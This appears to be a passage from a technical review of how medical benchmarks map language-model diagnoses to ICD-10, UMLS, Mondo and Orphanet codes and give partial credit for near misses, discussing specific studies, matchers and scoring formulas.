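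Most of GPT-4's wrong codes began with at least three correct characters, which suggests that the models could interpret the descriptions but had difficulty reproducing arbitrary strings. Soroush and colleagues suspect that common codes appeared more often in the models' training data, and the results fit this. GPT-4 scored 75.5% on 200 codes sampled according to how often the hospital used them. The models had no access to search or other tools.

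Training a language model on the classification itself helps it assign the right code. Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, trained eight open models on more than 500,000 questions and answers generated from German coding catalogues and tested them on 2,024 short tumour diagnoses from a hospital in Mainz. The models gave the exact code for 1.4% to 24% of the diagnoses before training and for 41% to 58% afterwards. The trained models got the first three characters right for 73% to 83% of the diagnoses.

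Newer models need less help, at least for three-character categories. Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026), in *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, compared several methods on 1,511 short diagnoses in Russian:

| Method | Right category |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on coded diagnoses | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.5 choosing from the classifier's ten best candidates | 80.4% |
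| GPT-5.6-Sol writing the code | 81.0% |
| Combined system, with Qwen3.5 used for 32% of cases | 83.2% |

GPT-5.6-Sol, writing the code from memory, did about as well as Qwen3.5 did choosing from a list of ten candidates, so writing from memory is clearly no longer hopeless. This isn't a clean comparison of the two methods, though, because the language models were different. The classifier that supplied the list also left out the right category in 7% of cases, and no reranker could have chosen correctly in those.

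Full codes remain harder. In an experiment in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), a language model could ask unlimited questions about the descriptions of the correct codes but had to write the codes itself. It reached an F1 of only 44%, and a system that looked up codes by description did better. A search index contains rare codes as well as common ones. A model that writes codes has to recall them from memory, which makes rare codes a particular problem, according to *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026).

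Searching prevents invented codes much more reliably than wrong ones. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two Claude models on SNOMED CT, whose codes are long numbers. Between 11% and 19% of the codes the models wrote from memory did not exist. When the models chose from five search results instead, invented codes almost disappeared, but at most 20% of their answers matched the reference. That figure probably understates their ability, because the reference came partly from the researchers' own commercial software and favours answers that divide up a text the way that software does.

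None of these studies compares searching with writing full ICD-10 codes using the same current model and the same disease names. Searching also helps when scoring a benchmark because a person can inspect the candidates and see where a mistake arose.

### Sibling and cousin codes

Many coding errors are near misses, which Yuan and colleagues describe using family terms. Siblings are codes with the same parent, such as K70.0 and K70.1. Cousins have the same grandparent but different parents, such as the influenza codes J10.0 and J11.1.

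Yuan and colleagues measured how often language models make such errors when coding outpatient notes. With a simple prompt, the best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 of 43.0% for exact codes. Ignoring the lowest level of the code tree raised this to 49.6%, and ignoring the lowest two raised it to 53.8%. Near misses therefore lowered the model's F1 by about 11 points. Most of its remaining errors were more distant codes, missing codes or codes it should not have given.

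To correct errors, the team had a language model check the codes after writing them. For each code, a program collected its siblings, its cousins and any codes linked to it in the official index, usually a few dozen in all. The language model then reread the note and chose the best fit. In one case, it changed M25.561, pain in the right knee, to its sibling M25.562, pain in the left knee.

When the right code was always among the sibling codes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it 88.3% of the time from descriptions alone and 82.5% from codes alone. This supports Lim and colleagues' decision to show names rather than codes to GPT-4o.

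In the full system, checking helped weak models more than strong ones. It raised Claude 3 Haiku from 41.6% to 47.2% but left an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet unchanged at about 55.5%. Yuan and colleagues also report a 16-point gain for Haiku, of which about 15 points came from training it on 67 coded notes and less than one from checking.

### Coding a hospital record is a different task

Most research on automatic ICD-10 coding is about billing, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well a program can map a single disease name. A medical coder reads a whole record, finds every condition the rules require, decides which was the main reason for treatment and puts the rest in order. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) lists further requirements that mapping a name doesn't involve, such as stating whether an injury is being treated for the first time.

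*Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* (Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi, 2025) tested 11 language models on 1,500 hospital discharge summaries. No model had an F1 above 57% on any task, and scores fell as the codes became more specific. But the correct codes included some that no doctor would put in a differential diagnosis, such as Y92 (the place where an injury happened) and Z79 (long-term use of a medicine).

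Some billing rules would be wrong for scoring a diagnosis. For example, American outpatient coders are allowed to code only confirmed conditions, and Yuan and colleagues count it as an error when a model codes a suspected one. A differential diagnosis consists almost entirely of suspected conditions, so a coder who followed this rule would leave most of the list uncoded.

Mapping a single name is harder in one respect, because there is no record to consult when the name is vague. "Tumour of the right kidney", an entry in the data of Lenz and colleagues, is C64 if the tumour is malignant, D30.0 if it is benign and D41.0 if its behaviour is uncertain. These codes are in three different blocks. The hospital used C64, but the name alone doesn't show that the tumour is malignant. DDXPlus includes a similarly vague name, "pulmonary neoplasm", which Lim and colleagues list under C34, a code for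 malignant tumours only.

### Names that don't fit one code

The residual categories for "other" and "unspecified" conditions are often confused because their titles are so similar. "Other" means that the doctor knows the exact condition but ICD-10 has no separate code for it. "Unspecified" means that the record lacks the detail. Given "unspecified adverse effect of anesthesia", GPT-3.5 wrote the code for "other specified adverse effects", according to Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024).

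Searching can go wrong in the same way. For a patient with bronchiectasis, a chronic widening of the airways, one model in the test by Lim and colleagues suggested "pneumonia" and another "infectious pneumonia". The first answer got J18, for pneumonia with no organism specified. The second got J16.8, for pneumonia due to "other specified" organisms. The word "infectious" moved the answer to another category, although it names no organism and adds almost no medical information.

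A correct symptom code can also seem out of place. ICD-10 has a separate chapter for symptoms and abnormal findings, with codes that begin with R. It includes pleurisy (R09.1), an inflammation of the lining of the lungs that most doctors would call a respiratory disease. Pleurisy with fluid around the lungs is coded under J90 in the respiratory chapter, but a model that answers just "pleurisy" gets a code far from the other lung diseases.

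Some diagnosis names combine two conditions. ICD-10-CM occasionally has a single code for the pair, such as E11.65 for type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar. Otherwise the answer needs two codes, but Lim and colleagues' program can return only one. The prompt in *Using LLMs for Multilingual Clinical Entity Linking to ICD-10* (2025) allows several codes for one term, which would keep both codes for tuberculous meningitis. That preserves more of the meaning, but a scorer must then decide whether an answer with two codes counts as one diagnosis or two.

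National versions of ICD-10 add errors unrelated to medicine. The WHO version codes a fracture of a lumbar vertebra as S32.0, with no subdivisions. Only the American version has S32.000, so the program could not have made its "error" on lumbar compression fracture with the WHO list.

The year of the edition can also matter. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* gives M54.50 as an example of a code hallucinated by a language model, because the reference was M54.5, low back pain. But the US version split M54.5 into three more specific codes in October 2021, and the model's answer, M54.50, is now the valid code for low back pain with no further detail. To avoid such cases, a benchmark needs to use the same version and year for both the reference diagnoses and the search index.

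## How is free text mapped to UMLS or another disease vocabulary?

A program can check whether a model's "heart attack" is the same disease as a benchmark's "myocardial infarction" by looking for the UMLS concept behind each name, a task called concept linking. This resembles the ICD-10 search described above, but the index is much larger and the program usually has the option to return no match.

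### How concept linking works

A linker starts from an index that pairs each name in UMLS with its CUI. If a model's answer is in the index, the linker only has to look it up. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" have the same CUI because UMLS lists them as synonyms.

Other names need an inexact search, which produces a list of candidates. Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) built such a search tool in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*. It ignores capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and returns the ten best CUIs. It lists exact matches first, followed by names that share words with the query, which it ranks with a standard search formula that gives rare words more weight.

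Many linkers then reject any candidate whose similarity score falls below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, many real diseases stay unlinked, but if it is too low, the program may link "influenza A pneumonia" to plain "pneumonia" and lose the influenza.

The last step is to choose a CUI. The program can take the candidate with the highest score, but some names belong to more than one concept. "Cold", for example, can mean a low temperature or the common cold. UMLS gives every concept a semantic type, such as "Disease or Syndrome", which a program can use to rule out the temperature meaning.

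scispaCy, SapBERT and CODER come up repeatedly in this work. scispaCy, an open-source toolkit for biomedical text, finds candidate concepts by comparing short sequences of letters, scores them and returns their CUIs. SapBERT and CODER are encoders, models that turn a name into an embedding. Both were trained on UMLS synonyms so that different names for one concept get similar embeddings. An encoder can be used to compare any two names, including ones that UMLS doesn't contain, but the comparison gives a distance, not a CUI.

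### Encoders confuse synonyms with neighbouring diseases

A simpler method is to skip the CUI and count two names as the same disease whenever their embeddings are close. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They were studying whether nine language models abandon a diagnosis when a simulated patient insists on another, so they had to tell a changed diagnosis from a reworded one.

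The team wrote 17 pairs of disease names and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two names in each pair. The table shows the results for all four pairs of everyday synonyms and all six pairs of related but different diseases.

| Pair | Same disease? | BioBERT | SapBERT | CODER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension / high blood pressure | yes | 0.228 | 0.105 | 0.062 |
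| Influenza / flu | yes | 0.553 | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Cerebrovascular accident / stroke | yes | 0.403 | 0.188 | 0.113 |
| Myocardial infarction / heart attack | yes | 0.400 | 0.222 | 0.148 |
| Allergic / vasomotor rhinitis | no | 0.210 | 0.236 | 0.102 |
| Carpal / cubital tunnel syndrome | no | 0.193 | 0.170 | 0.115 |
| Hypertension / hypotension | no | 0.524 | 0.537 | 0.190 |
| Pneumonia / bronchitis | no | 0.475 | 0.421 | 0.192 |
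| Type 2 / type 1 diabetes | no | 0.258 | 0.204 | 0.203 |
| Acute kidney injury / chronic kidney disease | no | 0.381 | 0.526 | 0.261 |

BioBERT, an encoder that was not trained on UMLS synonyms, does badly. It places "influenza" and "flu" farther apart than "hypertension" and its opposite, "hypotension". SapBERT and CODER do much better, but neither completely separates pairs of synonyms from pairs with different meanings.

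Manoranjan and colleagues compared each of the four synonym pairs with each of the six neighbouring pairs, which gives 24 comparisons. An encoder passes a comparison if it places the synonyms closer together than the neighbouring pair. SapBERT and CODER each passed 21, and a second version of SapBERT passed 22. The general biomedical encoders BioBERT and BioClinical ModernBERT each passed 8.

No cut-off separates all the synonyms from the false matches. With CODER, a cut-off of 0.15 accepts all four pairs of synonyms, but it also matches carpal tunnel syndrome with cubital tunnel syndrome, which affects a different nerve. A cut-off low enough to reject both false matches would also reject the correct matches for heart attack and stroke.

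More detailed names are also hard to match correctly. The CODER distance from allergic rhinitis is 0.103 to seasonal allergic rhinitis, a form of it, and 0.102 to vasomotor rhinitis, a different condition. Acute kidney injury is 0.203 from a longer name that adds only the cause, damage from the contrast dye used in scans, so the limit of 0.15 separates the two names.

The test had only seventeen handmade pairs, and the team used the same pairs to choose both the encoder and the limit. But false matches also occur in real benchmark data. In MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 4.5% of wrong answer options lie within 0.15 of the right answer, compared with 11.9% in DiagnosisArena, which uses longer and harder case reports. CODER distance is also almost unrelated to how similar two diseases' symptoms are, so a larger distance doesn't reliably mean a worse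 diagnosis.

### A matcher in two steps

Since an encoder alone makes too many false matches, Manoranjan and colleagues use it only when UMLS can't settle the question:

1. scispaCy looks for a UMLS concept for each name and accepts a link only if its score is above 0.85. If both names link, they count as the same disease only if they have the same CUI.
2. If a name doesn't link, CODER compares the two. They count as the same disease if the distance is below 0.15.

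The first step matches "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction". Because carpal and cubital tunnel syndrome are separate concepts, this step should also keep them apart before CODER can merge them.

The second step handles names such as "Pyogenic hepatic abscesses due to Fusobacterium species", which has no UMLS entry. A model might later call the same condition "Fusobacterium pyogenic hepatic abscesses". The distance between the two names is 0.037, so the matcher correctly treats them as one diagnosis.

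The team checked 30 pairs that had reached the second step, all from one model's answers on DiagnosisArena. Every pair below 0.15 was a rewording, and all those above it were real changes. This is encouraging, but a sample of 30 could easily miss an error that affects a few per cent of comparisons.

The share of comparisons that CODER decides varies with the cases. On MedQA, UMLS decided 81% to 92% of the comparisons between a model's first and last diagnoses for eight of the nine models, and 71% for the ninth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On DiagnosisArena, where the names are more specific, UMLS decided only 31% to 80%, so CODER decided more than two thirds of the comparisons for at least one model. CODER can't be left out, because comparing the names that weren't linked to UMLS as plain text would have raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of changed diagnoses on DiagnosisArena by 22 percentage points.

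The paper isn't entirely clear about where it used the matcher. The main text says that a model has adopted the patient's belief if the CODER distance is below 0.15, while an appendix says that all reported rates use both steps. Anyone repeating the study needs to know which is right, because with CODER alone, a switch to cubital tunnel syndrome would count as agreement with a patient who insists on carpal tunnel syndrome.

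The same tools can also show that a name is not a disease. In some conversations, the patient claimed to have an invented condition, such as "Avernex syndrome". The team kept an invented name only if scispaCy found no UMLS concept for it with a similarity above 0.7.

### Scoring by exact concept

Le Bronnec and Yokota use no encoder and give credit only for identical CUIs. Their test uses 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a differential diagnosis written by physicians and a final diagnosis. The reference for each case is the set of CUIs for the final diagnosis and all the diseases in the differential, usually about eight CUIs.

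The CUIs came from a frozen copy of one UMLS release, so later changes to UMLS can't alter the scores. OpenAI's coding agent Codex assigned them with the search tool. Codex could try different search terms, read definitions and decide that no concept fitted. It found at least one CUI for 2,179 of the 2,190 diseases in the differentials and for 296 of the 302 final diagnoses.

When a name was ambiguous, Codex could keep several CUIs, as it did for 148 of the diseases. This avoids an arbitrary choice but can lower recall. Suppose a reference contains seven diseases, one of which has two CUIs, for a total of eight CUIs. A model that names all seven diseases but gives only one CUI for the ambiguous disease has a recall of 7/8.

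The scorer uses only the first seven diagnoses in each answer. It calculates precision by comparing UMLS concept identifiers (CUIs), and for recall it counts every reference diagnosis that the model finds across several attempts. In one experiment with four open models, each tested with and without a reasoning mode, precision ranged from 20% to 26%, and five attempts combined found 30% to 35% of the reference diagnoses.

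Some of those low scores may reflect poor coding, because each model had to find the CUIs for its own answers. A model that diagnosed well but searched badly would lose points, and two models could assign different codes to the same name. Lim and colleagues avoided the second problem by coding each distinct name once and using the result for all models. Exact matching also gives no credit for a concept that is slightly too broad or too narrow.

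The results show why counting distinct strings would be misleading. Over five attempts per case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash without its reasoning mode gave an average of 4.8 differently worded correct diagnoses, but these covered only about a third of the reference list, or fewer than three concepts on a list of average length.

### Mondo and the names of genetic diseases

Exact matching penalises diagnoses of genetic diseases especially heavily, because one clinical condition can have many genetic subtypes. Bardet-Biedl syndrome, for example, can result from changes in any of at least 22 genes. A doctor who knows only the patient's symptoms can recognise the syndrome but usually not the subtype.

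*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) used Mondo to deal with this. The study took 5,213 solved cases, covering 378 genetic diseases, from 726 publications. Experts had recorded each patient's features in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary for signs, symptoms and test findings. A program turned these records into short descriptions of the patient's sex, age and features, including those doctors had looked for and not found. Seven language models read the descriptions and returned ranked lists of diseases.

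The team compared them with Exomiser, an established program that the UK's Genomic Medicine Service uses. Exomiser normally combines a patient's features with DNA data, but here it received only the HPO terms. It returns disease codes, so its answers needed no mapping from free text.

For each diagnosis from the language models, the program first looked for an exact match among Mondo's names and synonyms. If it found none, a second tool, CurateGPT, proposed the closest term, and the program accepted it if the match was good enough. The program assigned a Mondo term to 94.0% of the diagnoses, but this figure includes any wrong matches.

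An answer was correct if its Mondo identifier was the same as the reference's, equivalent to it, or slightly broader. If the reference was "geleophysic dysplasia 2", "geleophysic dysplasia" also counted. The same rule applied to Exomiser. The paper describes the reference as a "close descendant" of an acceptable broader answer, but its methods section gives no maximum number of steps between the two. A loose limit would make the test much easier, because a model could get credit for naming a large family of diseases.

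| System | First | In the first 3 | In the first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B, a medical model | 19% | 28% | 31% |

The unmapped answers are unlikely to explain Exomiser's lead. If they were right as often as the mapped ones, mapping them all would raise o1-preview's top-1 accuracy from 23.6% to about 25%. Even if 6% of its first answers were unmapped and all were right, its accuracy would reach only about 30%.

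The form of the cases may matter more. Exomiser works with HPO terms, and experts had carefully chosen the terms for these cases. A language model can also use the story in a patient's notes, but most of it was missing here. Reese and colleagues also overlap with the group that develops Exomiser and Mondo, so they had every reason to run Exomiser well.

### The same cases in nine languages

Much of the same team had earlier used this method in *Consistent Performance of GPT-4o in Rare Disease Diagnosis Across Nine Languages* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025). They translated 4,967 case descriptions but asked GPT-4o to answer only in English, so that one set of Mondo names would work for every language. They also asked for disease names instead of Mondo codes, because language models tend to invent codes.

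GPT-4o returned more than 210,000 diagnoses but used only 6,733 different names. Depending on the language, 2.3% to 5.6% of the diagnoses could not be mapped and were counted as wrong. GPT-4o put the right disease first in 19.8% of cases in English and in 16.9% to 20.5% in the other languages.

Chimirri and colleagues could not say whether failed mappings explain the small differences between languages. The failures probably explain only part of them. If right and wrong answers fail to map equally often, a 5.6% failure rate lowers the score of a model with 20% accuracy by about one point, but the best and worst languages differ by 3.6 points.

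The percentages exclude the 255 cases in Japanese and one in English in which GPT-4o gave no diagnosis. Counting these as wrong would lower the Japanese score from 16.9% to 16.0%.

### Mapping to Orphanet codes

Orphanet is a European catalogue of rare diseases with its own codes and hierarchy. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* to test RareSeek-R1, a language model they had trained for rare diseases. GPT-4o extracted the disease names from each answer, and an online service run by the Monarch Initiative, Mondo's parent project, converted them to Orphanet codes.

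The team excluded any name without an Orphanet code. This could inflate the score of a model that lists common diseases, since most of them are not in Orphanet. If a model ranks a common disease first and the right rare disease second, deleting the first name may move the right answer to the top. Counting the unmapped name as a wrong answer would keep the original ranking.

Like Mondo, Orphanet lets a scorer accept a broader name. Yang and colleagues report a score for exact matches and a second score that accepts the parent of the reference diagnosis. Under the second score, "cryoglobulinemic vasculitis" counts as correct for "mixed cryoglobulinemia type II".

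Some parent terms are so broad that they give little information about the patient. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore credit a broader answer on their main benchmark of free-text cases only if it covers fewer than ten disorders in Orphanet. For a deficiency of one enzyme that breaks down long-chain fats, they accept the slightly wider group of enzyme deficiencies but not "metabolic disease with cataract".

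Their rule, however, gives zero to an answer more specific than the reference, so "influenza A pneumonia" would score nothing against "influenza". This penalises unsupported detail, but also correct subtypes that the reference doesn't mention.

For their own hospital cases, Chen and colleagues accepted only exact matches and synonyms, because many of the real diagnoses didn't correspond directly to an Orphanet code.

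### Is Exomiser still ahead?

Reese and colleagues tested language models from early 2025 or before, and newer results are less favourable to Exomiser. Yang and colleagues used the same 5,213 cases, again without genetic data. Exomiser put the right disease first in 27.0% of cases, compared with 21.0% for RareSeek-R1 by itself and 41.4% for RareSeek-R1 when it could retrieve facts from a database of diseases, symptoms and genes.

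Exomiser's 27.0% in the RareSeek-R1 study is 8.5 points below its 35.5% in the study by Reese and colleagues. The scoring rules probably account for some of the difference, since one study accepted broader Mondo terms and the other used Orphanet codes, but the versions of Exomiser and its data may also have differed. RareSeek-R1's 41.4% therefore can't safely be compared with the 35.5%. Comparing it with the 27.0% is fairer, although RareSeek-R1's training data included 30,101 published case reports, which may have included some of the test cases.

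Chen and colleagues also report that their model, RaDaR, outperformed Exomiser on these cases. RaDaR included the right disease among its first five answers 48.17% of the time. In the original study, Exomiser's top-3 accuracy was 46.3% and its top-10 accuracy was 58.5%, so its top-5 accuracy must have been between the two and might have matched or exceeded RaDaR's.

Other sets of cases give mixed results. *GraphRareBench* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each system a fixed list of diseases to rank, typically 69 per case, so there was no free text to map. It scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, the average across cases of 1 divided by the right disease's position, so first place earns 1 and second place 0.5.

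| Test, without genetic data | Measure | Exomiser | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues, 5,213 cases | Top-1 accuracy | 35.5% | 23.6% (o1-preview) |
| Yang and colleagues, same cases | Top-1 accuracy | 27.0% | 41.4% (RareSeek-R1 with retrieval) |
| Yang and colleagues, 1,197 other cases | Top-1 accuracy | 23.2% | 35.3% (GPT-5) |
| Guo and colleagues, 237 cases | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.322 | 0.247 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |

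LIRICAL, another traditional program, scored 0.502 in the last test, higher than both systems. The cases in that test came from disease profiles instead of real patients, and Guo and colleagues had replaced most symptoms with more general terms. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose to 0.313 when it received the original terms.

Language models compare much more favourably with Exomiser on hospital records. On 4,306 records from the hospitals that supplied much of its training data, RareSeek-R1 ranked the right disease first in 68.4% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 19.2% when it received only the HPO terms that a program had extracted from the records, while Exomiser reached 5.7% using terms of this kind. Adding genetic data doesn't necessarily put Exomiser back in the lead. *RareCollab* (2026) reports that its system, which is built around language models, found the cause of a genetic disease more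 often than Exomiser when both had DNA data.

Exomiser therefore did outperform the language models in the original study when symptoms were carefully coded, but its lead no longer holds for language models in general. No comparison in the table includes a leading general model from late 2026.

### Which vocabulary to use

UMLS is the natural choice for deciding whether two names mean the same disease when the cases come from all of medicine. It has far more synonyms than ICD-10, and a person can look up a disputed CUI. Its main weakness is that some long, specific names have no entry, so a scorer needs a fallback and should report how often it was used.

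Mondo suits genetic and rare diseases better because it links clinical diseases to their subtypes, so a scorer can accept an answer that is as precise as the symptoms allow. Orphanet codes make sense when the reference diagnoses already have them and every case is a rare disease. If common diseases are also plausible answers, Mondo is safer because it covers both common and rare diseases.

ICD-10 is most convenient for hospital data that already has ICD-10 codes and for lists of fairly common diseases, such as the 49 in DDXPlus. It works poorly for telling rare diseases apart because many of them share a category. But it gives nearly every disease one place in a single tree, so the distance between two diagnoses is easy to calculate.

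A benchmark can also store both kinds of code, so a scorer can use the CUI to recognise synonyms and the ICD-10 code to give partial credit for a near miss.

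## How can a near miss earn partial credit?

A diagnosis can still earn credit when its code differs from the reference code. Some scoring rules give certain inexact answers full credit. Others give a fraction of a point based on how close the two codes are in a disease tree. The same answer can earn anything from zero to full credit under different rules, so a partial-credit score is hard to interpret without its formula.

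### Accepting a broader or a narrower name

The simplest rules keep the choice between right and wrong but widen what counts as right. A disease's ancestors are the broader categories above it in the tree, and its descendants are the more specific entries below it. If p is the predicted diagnosis and g is the reference, the two options are:

- broader names count: p = g, or p is an ancestor of g
- narrower names count: p = g, or p is a descendant of g

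Reese and colleagues accept broader names, as do Yang and colleagues in their more lenient score.

In *Note2Chat*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested language models that interview a simulated patient and then list possible diagnoses. The judge, the language model Qwen2.5-32B, accepts an exact match or a more specific subtype of the reference diagnosis. The 500 test cases come from hospital notes and cover only ten conditions, with broad labels such as "pneumonia" and "heart failure". In *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models* (2024), physicians used a similar rule, marking synonyms and subtypes of the reference as correct.

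In *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy*, Asiri, Ishaqui and colleagues (2026) used 138 teaching cases, each built around a medical image. They counted "MI" as a match for myocardial infarction, but not "acute coronary syndrome", the umbrella term that includes it. The paper describes synonyms both as a list that clinicians fixed in advance and as a matter for the author's discretion, so another team might not reproduce every match.

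The strict rule may have contributed to the low agreement on differentials. ChatGPT named the right disease in 80.4% of cases when given the image and a short history, but its lists contained on average only 7% of the diseases in the textbook's differentials. Gemini reached 36% and DeepSeek 33% under the same rule, so the rule alone probably doesn't explain ChatGPT's 7%.

Whether an answer is marked correct can depend on whether the scoring accepts broader or narrower names. If the reference diagnosis is influenza, "viral respiratory tract infection" is correct only when broader names count, because Mondo places influenza under it, and "influenza A pneumonia" only when narrower names count. Accepting broader names makes sense when the reference is more detailed than the patient's information can support, while accepting narrower ones suits benchmarks with coarse labels.

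Both rules give full credit or none, and neither gives credit for a sibling diagnosis, such as bronchitis when the reference is pneumonia. Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013) argue in *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* that an answer that is too broad or too narrow should get a reduced penalty based on its distance from the correct one.

### Scoring at one level of the tree

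Another option is to move both codes up to the same level and compare them there. An answer is right at the chapter level if it is in the same chapter as the reference, and likewise for blocks and categories.

In the earlier influenza example, every answer except "migraine" is correct at the chapter level, but only "flu" is correct at the category level.

A result of this kind is easy to explain because it is the share of cases in which a model found the right chapter or block. But a single cut-off can't separate degrees of error. If the correct diagnosis is flu, an answer of viral upper respiratory infection gets full credit at the chapter level but none one level down, where it scores the same as migraine. Lim and colleagues therefore report all four levels, with typical scores falling from about 60% for chapters to between 10% and 20% for subcategories.

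The scorer also needs a rule for codes without subcategories, such as J40 (bronchitis), because there is nothing to compare at the lowest level.

### Fixed points for each shared level

A scorer can combine the levels by giving more points for a closer match. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Assistant*, use equal steps of 0.2:

| What the two codes share | Credit | Example |
|---|---|---|
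| The whole code | 1.0 | J11.1 and J11.1 |
| The first four characters | 0.8 | S32.0 and S32.000 |
| The first three characters | 0.6 | J11.1 and J11.0 |
| The block | 0.4 | J11.1 and J10.0 |
| The first letter | 0.2 | J11.1 and J06.9 |
| None of these | 0 | J11.1 and G43.9 |

The program has to ignore the dot when it counts characters. Otherwise the dot in J11.1 and J11.0 would count as a fourth shared character, and the match would earn 0.8 instead of 0.6.

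The 0.2 step has a more serious problem. Guo and colleagues treat the first letter of a code as its chapter, but two ICD-10 chapters can share a letter, and one chapter can span several. The letter D covers part of the chapter on tumours and all of the chapter on blood diseases, so a benign polyp of the colon (D12) earns 0.2 against iron deficiency anaemia (D50). The letters A and B form a single chapter on infections, yet tuberculosis (A15) earns nothing against HIV disease (B20). A lookup table of chapter ranges would fix both errors.

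To score a whole list, the program takes the best match for each disease:

- recall = the average, over the reference codes, of the highest credit that any predicted code earns against each one
- precision = the average, over the predicted codes, of the highest credit that each one earns against any reference code

Suppose the reference contains influenza (J11.1) and pneumonia (J18), and the model answers only "influenza". The answer earns 1.0 against influenza and 0.4 against pneumonia, which is in the same ICD-10 block. Precision is 1, and recall is 0.7, the mean of the two scores, even though the model named only one of the two diseases.

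### What Dr. Assistant scored

Guo and colleagues trained Dr. Assistant, a medical language model, from the open model Qwen3-14B and tested it on 242 patient profiles. For each profile, it questioned a simulated patient and updated its list of suspected diseases. A language model assigned the ICD-10 codes, and a program scored the list after five rounds.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
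| Dr. Assistant | 0.507 | 0.472 | 0.489 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.475 | 0.533 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5 | 0.465 | 0.484 | 0.474 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 0.446 | 0.521 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.430 | 0.460 | 0.444 |

Guo and colleagues use recall as their main measure because they consider a missed disease more dangerous than a false alarm that a doctor can rule out. Dr. Assistant has the highest recall, but Gemini has the highest F1. Extra guesses can raise recall but never lower it, so recall favors longer lists. Dr. Assistant listed an average of 2.2 diseases per patient, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.

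A recall of 0.507 doesn't show how many diseases the model got exactly right. A model can score 0.5 by finding half of the diseases exactly and missing the rest completely, or by finding none exactly but having half of its best matches in the right category and the other half only in the right block.

Removing the second training stage, reinforcement learning, lowered recall to 0.393 but raised precision to 0.514. Removing the first stage left recall at 0.502, but the share of physician-judged comparisons that the model won fell by 18.8 points. The physicians judged the model's questions to patients, not its diagnoses, so changes in its win rate need not match changes in recall.

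Dr. Assistant's reported recall is 0.5426 for patients with one disease, 0.5067 for patients with several, and 0.5066 overall. These figures can't all be right, because an overall average can't be lower than both groups' averages. GPT-5's figures have the same problem. The column for patients with several diseases probably repeats the overall averages, so it gives no sound evidence about harder cases.

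The equal steps are also a choice that needs a reason. Picking the right chapter out of 22 is much easier than picking the right code out of thousands. Jiang, Sun and Goetz (2025), in *Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification*, dealt with this problem in a classification of patents by giving each level a weight proportional to the logarithm of its number of categories:

weight of a level = log(categories at that level) ÷ sum of these logarithms over all levels

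With 8 sections, 117 classes and 500 subclasses, the weights are about 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48. Jiang and colleagues used these weights to reward a model during training. On US patents, the resulting model found the right subclass 59.9% of the time, compared with 59.7% for one rewarded only for exact answers. Partial credit barely changed the model's accuracy, though it could still be useful for grading.

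### Counting shared ancestors

A scorer can avoid choosing points by treating each code as a set of nodes, where a node is any chapter, block, category or subcategory. Each set contains the code and all its ancestors. The usual measures then apply to the nodes:

- hierarchical precision = shared nodes ÷ nodes in the predicted set
- hierarchical recall = shared nodes ÷ nodes in the reference set
- hierarchical F1 = 2 × shared nodes ÷ (predicted nodes + reference nodes)

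The last line is the ordinary F1 formula, simplified for a single case. Lim and colleagues take the method from a 2006 paper by Kiritchenko, Matwin, Nock and Famili on sorting texts into categories. Kiritchenko, Matwin and Famili had also described it in *Functional Annotation of Genes Using Hierarchical Text Categorization*.

In one example, the true class is G, with ancestors B, C and E, and the wrong answer is F, whose only ancestor is C. Combining each class with its ancestors gives the sets {B, C, E, G} and {C, F}. They share only C, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 1/3. The calculation leaves out the root at the top of the tree because every class belongs to it, so including it would give every answer some credit.

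For influenza, the reference set is {J00-J99, J09-J18, J11, J11.1}. "Influenza A pneumonia" (J10.0) shares two of these four nodes and scores 0.5. "Viral upper respiratory infection" (J06.9) shares one and scores 0.25, and migraine shares none and scores 0.

Kiritchenko and colleagues wanted a measure that gives partial credit, penalizes distant errors more than close ones, and penalizes mistakes near the top of the tree more than mistakes near the bottom. They also wanted a vague but correct answer to score higher than a specific wrong one. The formula does this. When the correct code is J11.1, the category J11 scores 0.86 and the wrong subcategory J11.0 scores 0.75.

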